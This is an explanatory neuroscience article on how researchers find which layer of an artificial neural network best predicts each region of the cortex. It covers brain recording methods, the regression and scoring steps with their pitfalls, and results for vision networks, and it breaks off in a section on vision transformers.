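# Which layer of a neural network best predicts each region of the cortex, and why early and late layers differ

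## What are layers, voxels and encoding models?

Neuroscientists use artificial neural networks as models of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In the usual experiment, people lie in a scanner and look at photographs or listen to stories. Researchers run the same photographs or stories through a network built for another purpose, such as naming objects or predicting the next word. The network processes its input in successive steps called layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers, or vector. Researchers then fit a regression, called an encoding model, that predicts the activity at one spot of cortex from the numbers in one layer. They can repeat the fit for every layer and every spot, and colour each spot by the layer that best predicts its activity.

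Researchers can try every layer on every spot in the cortex and find which layer predicts each one best. If the brain and the network go through similar stages in a similar order, an early best layer marks an early stage of processing in the brain. That may be true, at least in places. But the best layer also depends on the scanner, how the network is built and the regression, any of which can produce a pattern that has little to do with stages of processing.

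### Recording the cortex

Most maps of best layers come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Active neurons use more oxygen, and within about two seconds local blood flow rises by more than enough to replace it. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, put the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen use at only 10–15%, so the share of haemoglobin without oxygen falls. Haemoglobin without oxygen disturbs the magnetic field around it, so having less of it strengthens the signal, typically by 0.6–0.8% of the baseline. The signal follows the input to a patch of cortex and the processing within it more closely than the spikes the patch sends elsewhere.

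The blood response is slow. By the same review's figures it peaks 4–6 seconds after the neural activity and takes about 12–20 seconds to return to baseline. The delay varies, too. In the primary visual cortex, *BOLD response delays represent local cortical processing* reports an average lag of 4.9 seconds, with a range from 3.6 to 5.6 across sessions and participants. (BOLD, for "blood oxygenation level-dependent", is the usual name of the signal.)

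The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and records one number per voxel per scan, so each voxel yields a single time series. In *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) played 27 spoken stories, about six hours in all, to eight people. Their voxels were 2.6 mm wide, and the scanner took one image every two seconds, in which time a storyteller says about six words. By the time the response to a word peaks, the storyteller has said another twelve to eighteen. A voxel of that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, a similar story-listening study, kept roughly 90,000 voxels per person after discarding those far from the cortical surface.

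fMRI's great strength is that it covers the whole cortex, but its signal quality varies by region. Air in the sinuses and ear canals distorts the magnetic field nearby, and Koc and colleagues note that the signal can drop to nothing in the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes) and the lower temporal lobes. A network's poor score in these regions may therefore be due to signal loss caused by the air.

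Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures electrical activity directly, using electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain, typically in patients with epilepsy who already need the monitoring. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, recorded nine such patients during a 30-minute podcast, using a total of 1,330 electrodes and sampling the signal at least 512 times a second. The electrodes in a standard grid sit 5 or 10 mm apart, and clinicians choose the sites on medical grounds alone, so large parts of the cortex go unrecorded. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, analysed nine patients listening to the same podcast, with 46 usable electrodes in one frontal language region and six at the front tip of the temporal lobe.

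Magnetoencephalography (MEG) also tracks activity at the scale of milliseconds, and it doesn't require surgery. Sensors outside the head measure the magnetic fields that neurons produce. According to *Eavesdropping on Tinnitus Using MEG*, 10,000 to 50,000 neurons must be active in synchrony to produce a field strong enough to measure there. Sources disagree about how precisely MEG locates activity. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classes its spatial resolution as low, while *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* gives a figure of 2–5 mm. The finer figure depends on a mathematical reconstruction of where the fields came from, so it seems safer to treat MEG's spatial resolution as low. ECoG electrodes on the surface of the brain respond most to the crests of the cortical folds, while MEG responds most to the walls of the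 grooves, as *Large-scale brain networks and intra-axial tumor surgery* explains. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same region without either being wrong.

### The order of cortical regions

Vision has the best-studied series of regions. Signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, then to V2, V3, V4 and regions that respond to particular kinds of object. Along this route, according to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, signals arrive later, each neuron responds to a larger part of the scene, and responses depend more on what an object is than on its lines and contrasts. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles. According to *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* (Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe, 2023), V2 neurons are sensitive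 to natural textures, V4 neurons to combinations of features that make up a surface's shape, and neurons in the inferior temporal cortex to specific combinations such as a face. In people, the object-selective regions include the lateral occipital complex, the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes.

The standard route for speech runs from the thalamus to the primary auditory cortex, then to the side of the temporal lobe, then to the frontal lobe. The primary auditory cortex lies in a ridge called Heschl's gyrus. Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues (2021) recorded from this ridge with electrodes while people listened to stories, in *Functional characterization of human Heschl’s gyrus in response to natural speech*. The superior temporal gyrus runs beside Heschl's gyrus, along the outer face of the temporal lobe, and responds strongly to speech. The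 inferior frontal gyrus, further forward, contains Broca's area and is central to processing grammar and meaning. The angular gyrus is towards the back, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Neuroscientists usually count it as part of the default mode network, a group of widely separated regions whose activity rises and falls together. This network is active when people rest, remember or follow a plot.

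V1 and the primary auditory cortex are part of the sensory cortex, which receives signals from the eyes, ears and body. The angular gyrus and the rest of the default mode network are part of the association cortex, which combines information across senses and over time. Pham and colleagues describe a gradient between sensory and association cortex, which researchers derive from connectivity patterns in people at rest. Single neurons show a similar pattern, with activity that fades quickly in sensory areas and lasts longer in more integrative areas.

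The ordering is an approximation, and in places a poor one. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* lists direct connections from V1 to V3, to V4 and to the motion area MT, and notes that backward connections between areas outnumber forward ones in most cases. *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks* explains that the best-known wiring diagram of the primate visual cortex, by Felleman and Van Essen, sorts areas into levels by the direction of the connections between them, although audiences often assume that the levels count the synapses between an area and the eye. For speech, Hullett, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes*, tested for pathways that run straight from the thalamus or the primary auditory cortex to the frontal lobe, bypassing the steps between. No one knows exactly where one level stops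 and the next begins. The textbook order may therefore be wrong where a map of best layers departs from it.

### What a layer is

The layers of a network come in a known order. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the first layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, over the picture. Its output records how strongly each filter matches the picture at each position. After training, many of these filters respond to edges and colour contrasts. The second layer slides its own filters over the output of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and each of its units depends on a larger patch of the picture. Later convolutional layers build on the layers before them in the same way. AlexNet, a 2012 network that many vision studies use, has eight layers. The last three drop the grid of positions and combine information from the whole picture to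 choose among a thousand categories.

These networks clearly resemble the route from V1 to object-selective cortex, partly by design, but the resemblance is limited to the early response to an image. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* compares standard networks of this kind with roughly the first 150 milliseconds after an image appears, when signals in the visual system flow mostly forward.

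Most language models use a different design, the transformer. One example is GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many brain studies. Given the sentence "The boat drifted toward the bank," the model first looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token, usually a word or part of a word. At this point, "bank" has the same vector it would have in a sentence about mortgages, apart from a term that marks its position.

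The vectors then pass through 48 blocks, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network. For each word, attention assigns weights to that word and the ones before it, then mixes in information from them according to those weights. "The" can therefore draw only on itself. The vector at "boat" can include information from "The", and the vector at "drifted" can include information from "boat". The vector at "toward" can include the motion, and the vector at the second "the" can include the information that a destination should follow. At "bank", the mixture can include both "boat" and "drifted", which can shift the vector towards the side of a river and away from money. The feed-forward network then transforms each word's vector separately. After the last block, the model converts the vector at "bank" into probabilities for what comes next. The steps are rarely this distinct in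 real models, but information does flow this way.

Neither part of a block replaces the vector. Each computes a change and adds it. If x₂₂ is the vector for "bank" after block 22, then

x₂₃ = x₂₂ + a₂₃ + m₂₃,

where a₂₃ is the contribution of attention in block 23 and m₂₃ that of the feed-forward part. Written out from the start, the vector after block 48 is the original word vector plus 96 additions. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and "layer 22" in a brain study usually means the total after block 22.

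Neighbouring layers are therefore alike by construction. Suppose, for illustration, that one block's additions together are a tenth as long as the vector and point in a completely new direction. The cosine between the old and new vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is then 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. After ten such blocks it is still about 0.95. Actual additions vary a good deal in size, so the figures are only a guide. AlexNet has no such running total: each of its layers hands on a fresh set of numbers, and two neighbours can differ far more. (Some later convolutional networks do add, as transformers do.)

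Networks also differ in their number of layers. Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that has 32. Researchers can match layers across such models by relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. The halfway point is layer 24 in GPT-2 XL and layer 16 in the Llama 2 model.

### The encoding model

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the stimulus, and a decoding model does the reverse. For a story, a researcher takes the vectors from one layer and condenses them to one vector per scan, since each two-second scan covers about six words. The researcher then makes several delayed copies of these vectors so that the regression can find the lag of the blood response separately for each voxel. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello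 and Huth, 2026) uses four copies, delayed by one, two, three and four scans. For each voxel, the regression learns a weight for every number in every copy and predicts the signal as the weighted sum. The researcher then tests how well the prediction tracks the real signal during a story that wasn't used to fit the regression.

With GPT-2 XL, four copies of a layer's 1,600 features give each voxel's regression 6,400 weights. Fitting a regression for every combination of 48 layers and 90,000 voxels requires about 4.3 million regressions for one listener. Every voxel is then assigned a best layer, even if its activity is unrelated to the story, because one of the 48 scores has to be the highest.

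In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) treat each set of stimulus features as a hypothesis about what a voxel represents. If the features predict the voxel's activity on new data, that activity contains some of the same information, and the features that predict best are the best available hypothesis. They add that many voxels represent several kinds of information at once, and LeBel and colleagues likewise say that the method is not winner-take-all.

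The limits of a weighted sum also affect what "best" can mean. The pixels of a photograph determine everything that a convolutional network computes from it, so no later layer contains information about the picture that the pixels lack. Yet a weighted sum of pixels is a bad predictor of a region that responds to faces, because no fixed set of weights on pixels can detect a face wherever it appears. A later layer predicts the region better because its information is in a form that a weighted sum can use. In a transformer, layers also differ in the information they contain about a word's context. The starting vector for "bank" contains no information about the boat until attention adds it.

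The tutorial by Dupré la Tour and colleagues uses recordings of people watching short film clips to compare two sets of features: the motion on the screen and the categories of things in the scene. These represent separate hypotheses, so if one set predicts brain activity better than the other, the result has a fairly definite meaning. Layer 23 of a transformer, however, is layer 22 plus a small change, so if layer 22 predicts a voxel better than layer 23 does, the difference may mean almost nothing. If layer 22 predicts the voxel clearly better than layer 3 does, that is better evidence that the voxel's activity has something in common with the middle of the network, but it doesn't show what they have in common.

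## How is each voxel assigned its best layer?

Finding a voxel's best layer takes a series of steps, several of which can change the result. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, applied these steps to LeBel and colleagues' brain recordings of people listening to stories. Three of the eight volunteers in that dataset returned for many extra sessions, and each of the three heard about 20 hours of podcast stories in total. Cheng and colleagues fitted their regressions to 95 stories and kept three others for testing. They analysed the voxels within 8 mm of the middle of the cortical sheet, roughly 90,000 per person. One of their nine networks was OPT-1.3b, a Meta language model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector.

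### From words to scans

The researchers run the transcript of a story through the model and save each word's vectors from all 24 layers. These vectors depend on how much of the preceding story the model receives. Cheng and colleagues gave each word at least 256 tokens of preceding text, a little over a minute of speech. They used the method from *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023), which lets the context grow to 512 tokens, drops the older half and lets it grow again. Token 767 of a story therefore has 511 tokens of context, while token 768 has only 256. A window of constant length would keep the amount of context the same, but the model would have to process the whole window again for each word.

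Context length affects the layers unequally. A word's starting vector contains no context, so a short context window limits only what the later layers can add. This may make the early layers look better than they would with a longer window.

The next step is to convert the word features to the scanner's rate. LeBel and colleagues treat each feature as a row of spikes, one at the midpoint of each word, with heights equal to the feature's values. They smooth the row with a Lanczos filter, which removes fluctuations faster than one cycle every four seconds, the fastest that one scan every two seconds can capture. The height of the smoothed curve at the time of each scan becomes the feature's value for that scan. A simpler method averages the feature's values over the words in each two-second window, but a small shift in a word's timing can move it from one window to the next. With the filter,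 a word on the boundary counts half towards each side.

Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, compared four ways of combining the model's activations for the words in each scan, using a small version of GPT-2 and three story datasets. Averaging, summing and Lanczos filtering gave similar scores. Keeping only the last word in each scan gave consistently lower scores, presumably because the other words also affect the brain response.

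To allow for the slow blood response, Cheng and colleagues used four delayed copies of the features, so the predictors for the scan at time t are

xₜ = [hₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₂, hₜ₋₃, hₜ₋₄],

where h is one layer's resampled vector and t counts scans. For OPT-1.3b, that makes 8,192 numbers per scan. The alternative to delayed copies is to blur the features with a standard haemodynamic response, a fixed curve that rises and falls as the blood response typically does. This needs only a quarter of the weights, but it gives every voxel the same lag. A wrong lag does more harm to features that change with every word than to features that change slowly, so it could shift the best layer as well as lower the scores.

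Researchers haven't settled on a number of copies. Binhuraib and colleagues cite four language studies as representative, and these used none, four, six and eight. In their own tests on the LeBel recordings, scores rose until the copies spanned 9–12 seconds, and adding more brought little or no benefit. Picture experiments are simpler, because each picture is a separate event. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) compared the vision network DINOv3 with the brain, using each voxel's signal 5.5 seconds after a picture appeared.

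### Fitting the regression

For layer k, the predictors form a table Xₖ with one row per scan, about 33,000 in all, and one column for each of the 8,192 numbers. If yᵥ is the signal of voxel v over the same scans, ridge regression chooses the weights

ŵᵥₖ = arg min over w of ‖yᵥ − Xₖw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over the scans. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ. When λ is zero, ridge regression is the same as ordinary least squares, and larger values of λ shrink the weights towards zero.

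This penalty helps because a network's features are highly correlated. Suppose that two features are nearly identical, and that a voxel's activity rises by one unit when both features do. Least squares might give one feature a weight of 50 and the other a weight of −49, if those weights fit noise in the training stories. The prediction would then be badly wrong whenever the two features diverged in a new story. Ridge regression gives each feature a weight of about a half, because large weights of opposite sign would greatly increase the penalty.

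In the largest models, the weights can outnumber the scans. Each layer of OPT-66b has 9,216 numbers, so four copies need 36,864 weights, and least squares could reproduce the 33,000 training scans exactly, noise included. Ridge regression still gives an answer, but it can't make up for the missing data. Antonello and colleagues found that encoding scores stopped rising with model size at about 30 billion parameters, and they suspect the shortage of scans is the cause. Within one transformer, the problem doesn't obviously favour any layer, since all the layers have vectors of the same length. AlexNet's layers vary in size, from hundreds of thousands of numbers per picture in the first to only 1,000 in the last.

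The best λ varies with the layer and the voxel. Researchers find it by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate on training data left out of the fit. LeBel and colleagues cut the training recordings into pieces of 40 scans and set aside a random fifth of the pieces. They fit the regression to the rest once for each candidate λ and check how well each candidate predicts the pieces they set aside. They repeat this with a new random fifth each time, and recommend about 50 rounds if every voxel is to have its own λ. They then choose the λ that predicts best on average across the rounds, without using the test stories.

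The pieces last 80 seconds because neighbouring scans are alike. If researchers shuffled single scans instead, most of the left-out scans would sit between two training scans, and a regression could predict them largely from those neighbours. Binhuraib and colleagues measured this effect with artificial features that contain nothing about the story, where the similarity between two moments depends only on how close they are in time. Shuffling gave substantially higher scores than leaving out continuous stretches, and trimming the edges of each stretch lowered the scores further.

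Shuffling can also change which layer is best. For GPT-2 XL, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reports that middle layers predict best when the test data are continuous stretches, and that shuffling nearly reverses the ranking of the layers. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on whole stories left out of the fit.

### Scoring the predictions

The researchers now use the weights to predict each voxel's activity during the test stories. The encoding score is the correlation between the prediction and the recording,

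rᵥₖ = corr(yᵥ, Xₖŵᵥₖ),

where yᵥ and Xₖ now come from the test stories only. It is 1 if the predicted rises and falls match the real ones perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The size of the swings makes no difference, so a prediction that is always half as large as the real response still scores 1. This matters with ridge regression, because a strong penalty shrinks the predictions. LeBel and colleagues warn that such a model may explain very little of the variance and still reach a high correlation.

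Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the recording contains noise. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) points out that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of noisy data or a poor model of clean data. To tell these cases apart, researchers play the same test story several times. They treat the part of a voxel's response that recurs as signal and the rest as noise. Averaging the responses keeps the signal and shrinks the noise. Each of the three listeners heard one test story ten times and the other two stories five times each.

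The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect model could be expected to reach:

r_max = 1 / √(1 + P_noise / (N × P_signal)).

Here P_signal and P_noise are the variances of the signal and the noise in a single playing, and N is the number of playings. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.45 for one playing, 0.75 for five and 0.85 for ten. Dividing a voxel's score by its ceiling shows how close the model came to the best possible result. For example, a score of 0.30 with the five-playing ceiling of 0.75 becomes 0.40. Dividing by a ceiling close to zero gives extreme values, so LeBel and colleagues never divide by less than 0.3, and Antonello and colleagues never divide by less than 0.25.

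Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that a voxel may have a low noise ceiling because it doesn't respond reliably to the experiment, as one would expect of much of the visual cortex during a podcast, rather than because the recording is poor. Dividing a voxel's scores by its noise ceiling makes comparisons between voxels fairer, but it can't change the voxel's best layer, because all 24 scores are divided by the same number.

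### Taking the maximum

After repeating the fit and the scoring for every layer, the researchers pick the layer with the highest score:

k*ᵥ = arg max over k of rᵥₖ.

For OPT-1.3b and three listeners, this takes about 6.5 million regressions. All of a listener's voxels share the same predictors, so a computer can do much of the calculation once for all of them. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the ridge regressions in their study took roughly 1,000 hours on a machine with 128 processor cores.

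An invented example with three voxels and five layers shows how much information the last step discards.

| Voxel | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Frontal | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Flat | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 2 |

The auditory voxel's scores fall steadily, and the last is little more than half the first. The frontal voxel's scores more than double between layers 1 and 3 and then decline. Layers 3 and 4 are only 0.005 apart, so we can fairly claim only that one of those two predicts this voxel best. The flat voxel's scores all lie within 0.004 of each other. Layer 2 scores highest, but a different test story could easily have put any of the others first. A best-layer map gives all three voxels an equally definite colour, although only the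 first two have scores that differ meaningfully across layers.

A correlation over 250 independent scans has a standard error of about 1/√250, or 0.06. The five layers share much of that error because they are all used to predict the same noisy recording, so the differences between their scores are more stable than the scores themselves. But the flat voxel's top two layers differ by only 0.001, which is far too small to show that one predicts it better than the other.

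The usual significance test wouldn't remove the flat voxel from the map, because it compares each layer's score with chance and not with the other layers' scores. LeBel and colleagues cut the recorded response into blocks of ten scans, then repeatedly shuffle the blocks and recompute the correlation to find out how high a score can get by chance. With enough test data, a score of 0.10 can easily pass, and all five layers might pass in the flat voxel. Such a voxel might just follow the rate of speech, which a regression could probably estimate from any layer.

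Setting a minimum score doesn't solve the problem either. In one analysis of OPT-1.3b, Cheng and colleagues kept only the voxels that some layer predicted with a correlation above 0.2, about a third of the total for one listener. That rule keeps the auditory voxel but drops both the flat voxel and the frontal one, even though the frontal voxel has a clear profile. A more direct check would be to repeat the whole procedure on different test stories and see whether the same layer still predicts the voxel best.

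If researchers choose the best layer using the same stories they score it on, its score will be too high. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the layer on training data alone. Another approach combines several layers instead of choosing one. Antonello and colleagues blended the predictions of several layers of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, using a method adapted from *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, and mapped the weighted average of the layer numbers.

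### Other ways to pick a winner

Many studies report a best layer for a whole region. Binhuraib and colleagues averaged the scores of all the voxels in a region and took the layer with the highest average. For the small GPT-2, this was layer 6 in the language network, a set of regions that respond selectively to language, and layer 0 in the primary auditory cortex. Averaging reduces noise, but it can hide differences within the region. If half of a region's voxels were like the auditory voxel in the table and half were like the frontal one, the average profile would be 0.145, 0.165, 0.175, 0.158 and 0.115. Layer 3 would have the highest average, although layer 1 is best for half of the voxels. A middle layer can therefore be the best on average for a region, or for the entire cortex, without being the best for most of its voxels.

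Rescaling the scores can also mislead. Some profiles show each score as a fraction of the region's highest, or as a number of standard deviations from the region's average. Neither method changes the best layer, but both hide the size of the original differences. In standard deviations, the flat voxel appears to have the stronger preference, because its peak is 1.4 above its average and the frontal voxel's peak is 1.2 above its own.

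To plot the profiles of three regions, Raugel and colleagues divided each layer's scores by that layer's highest score in any of 15 regions. Applying the same scaling to the table changes the frontal voxel's best layer from 3 to 4 and the flat voxel's from 2 to 5. Layer 5 predicts nothing well, but because its highest score is only 0.12, the flat voxel's 0.100 becomes high after scaling. Such plots help identify the regions that a given layer predicts relatively well, but they are a poor guide to which layer best predicts a given region.

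Representational similarity analysis compares a region with each layer without using regression. Suppose people look at 100 pictures. For each pair of pictures, the researchers calculate how much the region's two patterns of voxel activity differ, for instance as 1 minus their correlation. This gives 4,950 numbers, one per pair. They do the same with the vectors from a layer and correlate the two lists, often by rank. The layer with the highest correlation is the region's best layer. Oota and colleagues list the full table of differences, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, among the field's most often used similarity measures.

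Similarity analysis has no weights to fit, so it can't overfit as a regression can. In its basic form, it counts every number in a layer's vector equally. If only a few dozen of 2,048 numbers carry the information that a region responds to, a regression can give them large weights, but in a similarity analysis the other 2,000 may obscure them. The two methods can therefore give different best layers for the same region. Similarity analysis also needs a pattern across many voxels, so it can't assign a best layer to a single voxel.

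### Summary scores for a whole network

A best-layer map contains tens of thousands of values, and researchers often want one number for how well the order of the layers matches the order of the regions. Raugel and colleagues calculate what they call a spatial score. They test 22 layers of DINOv3, find the best one for each location in the brain and express it as a relative depth from 0 to 1. They then measure the straight-line distance in millimetres from that location to V1, in a standard brain. The spatial score is the Pearson correlation between distance and relative depth:

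spatial score = corr(distance from V1, relative depth of the best layer).

The score is positive if locations further from V1 tend to have deeper best layers. Raugel and colleagues call distance from V1 a coarse approximation of the cortical hierarchy. It makes sense only for vision, and only roughly. For example, the primary auditory cortex is further from V1 than the fusiform face area is, but it is at the start of the auditory pathway in the cortex.

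In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) number V1 to V4 as regions 1 to 4 and a combined area of object-selective cortex as region 5, instead of measuring distances. Their data come from three people who looked at 1,250 photographs, 1,200 for fitting and 50 for testing. For the half of the score that comes from encoding models, they assign each voxel a best layer in the usual way, then calculate the rank correlation between region number and best layer across voxels.

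The other half reverses the prediction. For each of up to 1,000 randomly chosen units per layer, Nonaka and colleagues try to predict the unit's output from the voxels of each region in turn, and they assign the unit to the region that does this best. They then calculate the rank correlation between layer number and best region across units. The brain hierarchy score is the average of the two correlations. Both use Spearman's formula,

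ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²),

where aᵢ is the rank of the layer and bᵢ the rank of the region for voxel or unit i, and tied values share their average rank. Nonaka and colleagues chose ranks because the numbering of layers and regions has no natural scale: the step from V1 to V2 needn't equal the step from V4 to object-selective cortex. They leave out voxels and units that they can't predict above a statistical threshold.

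Their 29 networks have between 5 and 201 layers, which makes them awkward to compare directly. For each network, they therefore use the first layer, the last layer and three random layers in between. They calculate the score, repeat this 10,000 times with new random layers and report the average.

Because the spatial score is a correlation, it doesn't depend on which part of the network the best layers come from. Best layers that run from a relative depth of 0.50 near V1 to 0.60 in the frontal lobe can score the same as best layers that run from 0 to 1, so a network can score high even if its first and last layers aren't the best for any region. Flat profiles are a problem for both scores. A voxel that passes the threshold counts fully even if its best layer is little better than a random pick, and many such voxels pull the correlation towards zero. A low score may therefore mean that the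 layers and regions follow different orders, or only that too many profiles are flat.

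## Do early layers match sensory cortex in vision and hearing?

In vision, networks of very different designs usually predict V1 best from their early layers and object-selective regions best from later ones. In hearing, the order is similar, but middle layers, rather than early ones, tend to predict the primary auditory cortex best, and deeper layers best predict the areas around it. Several networks depart from this order, including some that are very good at recognising objects.

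### The first maps

*Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) presents one of the earliest best-layer maps. It uses existing recordings of one person's brain activity while they looked at greyscale photographs. Güçlü and van Gerven compared these with an eight-layer network, much like AlexNet, that had learned to name objects from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. For each of 25,915 voxels at the back of the brain, they chose the best layer by cross-validation on 1,750 photographs, then scored its predictions on another 120 so that the choice couldn't inflate the scores.

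Only 13% of the voxels scored clearly above chance. Among those, the average best layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, which responds to objects. Most voxels that matched the last three layers were further forward in the brain than this region.

Noise could distort these averages. If noise alone determined each voxel's best layer, the average would be 4.5, halfway between 1 and 8. Noise would therefore raise the average in any region whose true best layers are early. It may have had more effect in the lateral occipital complex, where the encoding score was 0.30, than in V1, where it was 0.51. But V4 also scored 0.30, and its average best layer was almost two layers earlier than that of the lateral occipital complex, a difference that noise can't easily explain.

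Whole layer profiles show more than averages of best layers. Eickenberg, Gramfort and colleagues (2016), in *Seeing it all*, computed them for the same set of photographs, using recordings from two people, and for film clips watched by a third. Their network, OverFeat, had six convolutional layers and three that combine information from the whole picture. Its first layer gave 1.2 million numbers per photograph, too many for the regression, so they blurred and thinned these to about 19,000. The loss of fine detail probably made the first layer a worse predictor. Even so, early layers predicted early visual areas best, and later layers predicted later areas best.

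Eickenberg and colleagues found this progression along both the ventral stream, which runs from the back of the brain into the temporal lobe and supports object recognition, and the dorsal stream, which runs up into the parietal lobe and supports judgements about space. They also used the fitted model to predict brain responses to pictures from quite different experiments, such as one comparing faces with places, and the predictions reproduced the known maps. Their results for photographs are not independent of Güçlü and van Gerven's, because the two studies share the pictures and at least one volunteer, so the film clips are stronger evidence that the pattern is general.

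In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) recorded the brain activity of fifteen people looking at 118 photographs of objects, once with fMRI and once with MEG. They compared the recordings with an eight-layer network trained on 683 categories of object. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares how a layer and a patch of cortex group the same pictures. In the fMRI data, the early layers matched only the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The later layers matched regions further forward, in both the ventral and the dorsal stream.

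They also used MEG to test whether deeper layers matched later brain activity. For each layer, they measured how long after a picture appeared the match was strongest. The match tended to peak later for deeper layers, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between layer number and peak time, but this result came from the last four layers. Among the first four, the trend was weak and ran the other way.

The same study included networks of the same design with different training. One with random weights gave a correlation of −0.6, so its deeper layers matched earlier brain activity. A network trained to classify scenes gave 0.44. Two others, trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels and on images of noise, gave correlations close to zero. The forward order in time therefore depended on learning real categories and didn't come from the eight-layer design alone.

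### Better recognition, weaker order

The networks in these three studies had similar, simple designs in which each layer passes its output only to the next. Engineers soon found more accurate designs, and Nonaka and colleagues tested whether the more accurate networks were also more brain-like. Their brain hierarchy score is high when a network's layers match V1, V2, V3, V4 and object-selective cortex in that order. They measured recognition accuracy as the percentage of pictures a network labels correctly in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection.

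| Network | Pictures labelled correctly | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.42 |
| VGG-16 | 71% | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 0.38 |
| Inception-v1 | 70% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-152-v2 | 78% | 0.14 |
| Inception-v4 | 80% | 0.10 |

Nonaka and colleagues estimated a rough ceiling for the brain hierarchy score by predicting each person's voxel responses from other people's brain activity, which gave 0.59. AlexNet reached about 70% of that ceiling and ResNet-152-v2 about a quarter. Across all 29 networks, those that were better at recognition tended to have lower brain hierarchy scores (correlation −0.73).

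Differences in design seem more important than accuracy, which probably does not itself weaken the order. VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception-v1 are almost equally accurate, but Inception-v1 scores much lower than the other two. CORnet-Z, the least accurate of the 29 networks, labels only 48% of the pictures correctly, yet it scores just 0.27.

Inception networks split each stage into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. A single layer can therefore contain some units that match V1 and others that match V4, which Nonaka and colleagues suggest is why most of the layers have no clear match. ResNets have skip connections, which carry the output of an earlier layer past the next few layers and add it back in, so V1-like information can reach layers near the end of the network. In ResNet-152-v2, the best-matching region moved back and forth between V1 and V3 from layer to layer, and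 only the final layer clearly matched object-selective cortex. ResNet-18 also has skip connections but scores as high as VGG-16, so they don't always have this effect. They may disrupt the order more in a network of 152 layers than in one of 18.

The clearest difference was between networks with and without fully connected layers before the output. Each unit in these layers receives input from the whole picture. In AlexNet, these layers best matched object-selective cortex, which gave the network a clear last step. Training also mattered, since AlexNet's score fell from 0.42 to 0.03 with random weights.

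However, the more accurate networks better predicted the activity of individual voxels in V4 and object-selective cortex. Recognition accuracy correlated with encoding score at 0.76 in V4 and 0.68 in object-selective cortex. A network can therefore model each region better even if its layers match the regions in a less orderly way.

### Vision transformers

Nonaka and colleagues' results suggest that vision transformers, now standard for many tasks, should show little order. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares, turns each into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block adds its output to a running total, so the network has skip connections from start to finish. Attention also lets every square draw on all the others from the first block onwards, whereas a unit in an early layer of a convolutional network depends only on a small part of the picture.

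These networks still show an order. Raugel and colleagues studied DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from pictures without labels. They trained eight versions from scratch. The largest had 7 billion parameters and 40 layers and learned from 1.7 billion pictures, mostly the kind of photograph people post online. Four smaller versions, with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, learned from the same pictures. The last three had 300 million parameters each and differed only in their training data: 10 million ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

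The fMRI data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs in a 7-tesla scanner. Its stronger field allows finer detail than the 3 tesla of most research scanners. The MEG data came from four people who looked at 22,500 pictures. The best-predicted voxel had an encoding score of 0.45, and the average across voxels was 0.09. The network also predicted some regions of the prefrontal cortex above chance, well beyond the usual visual areas.

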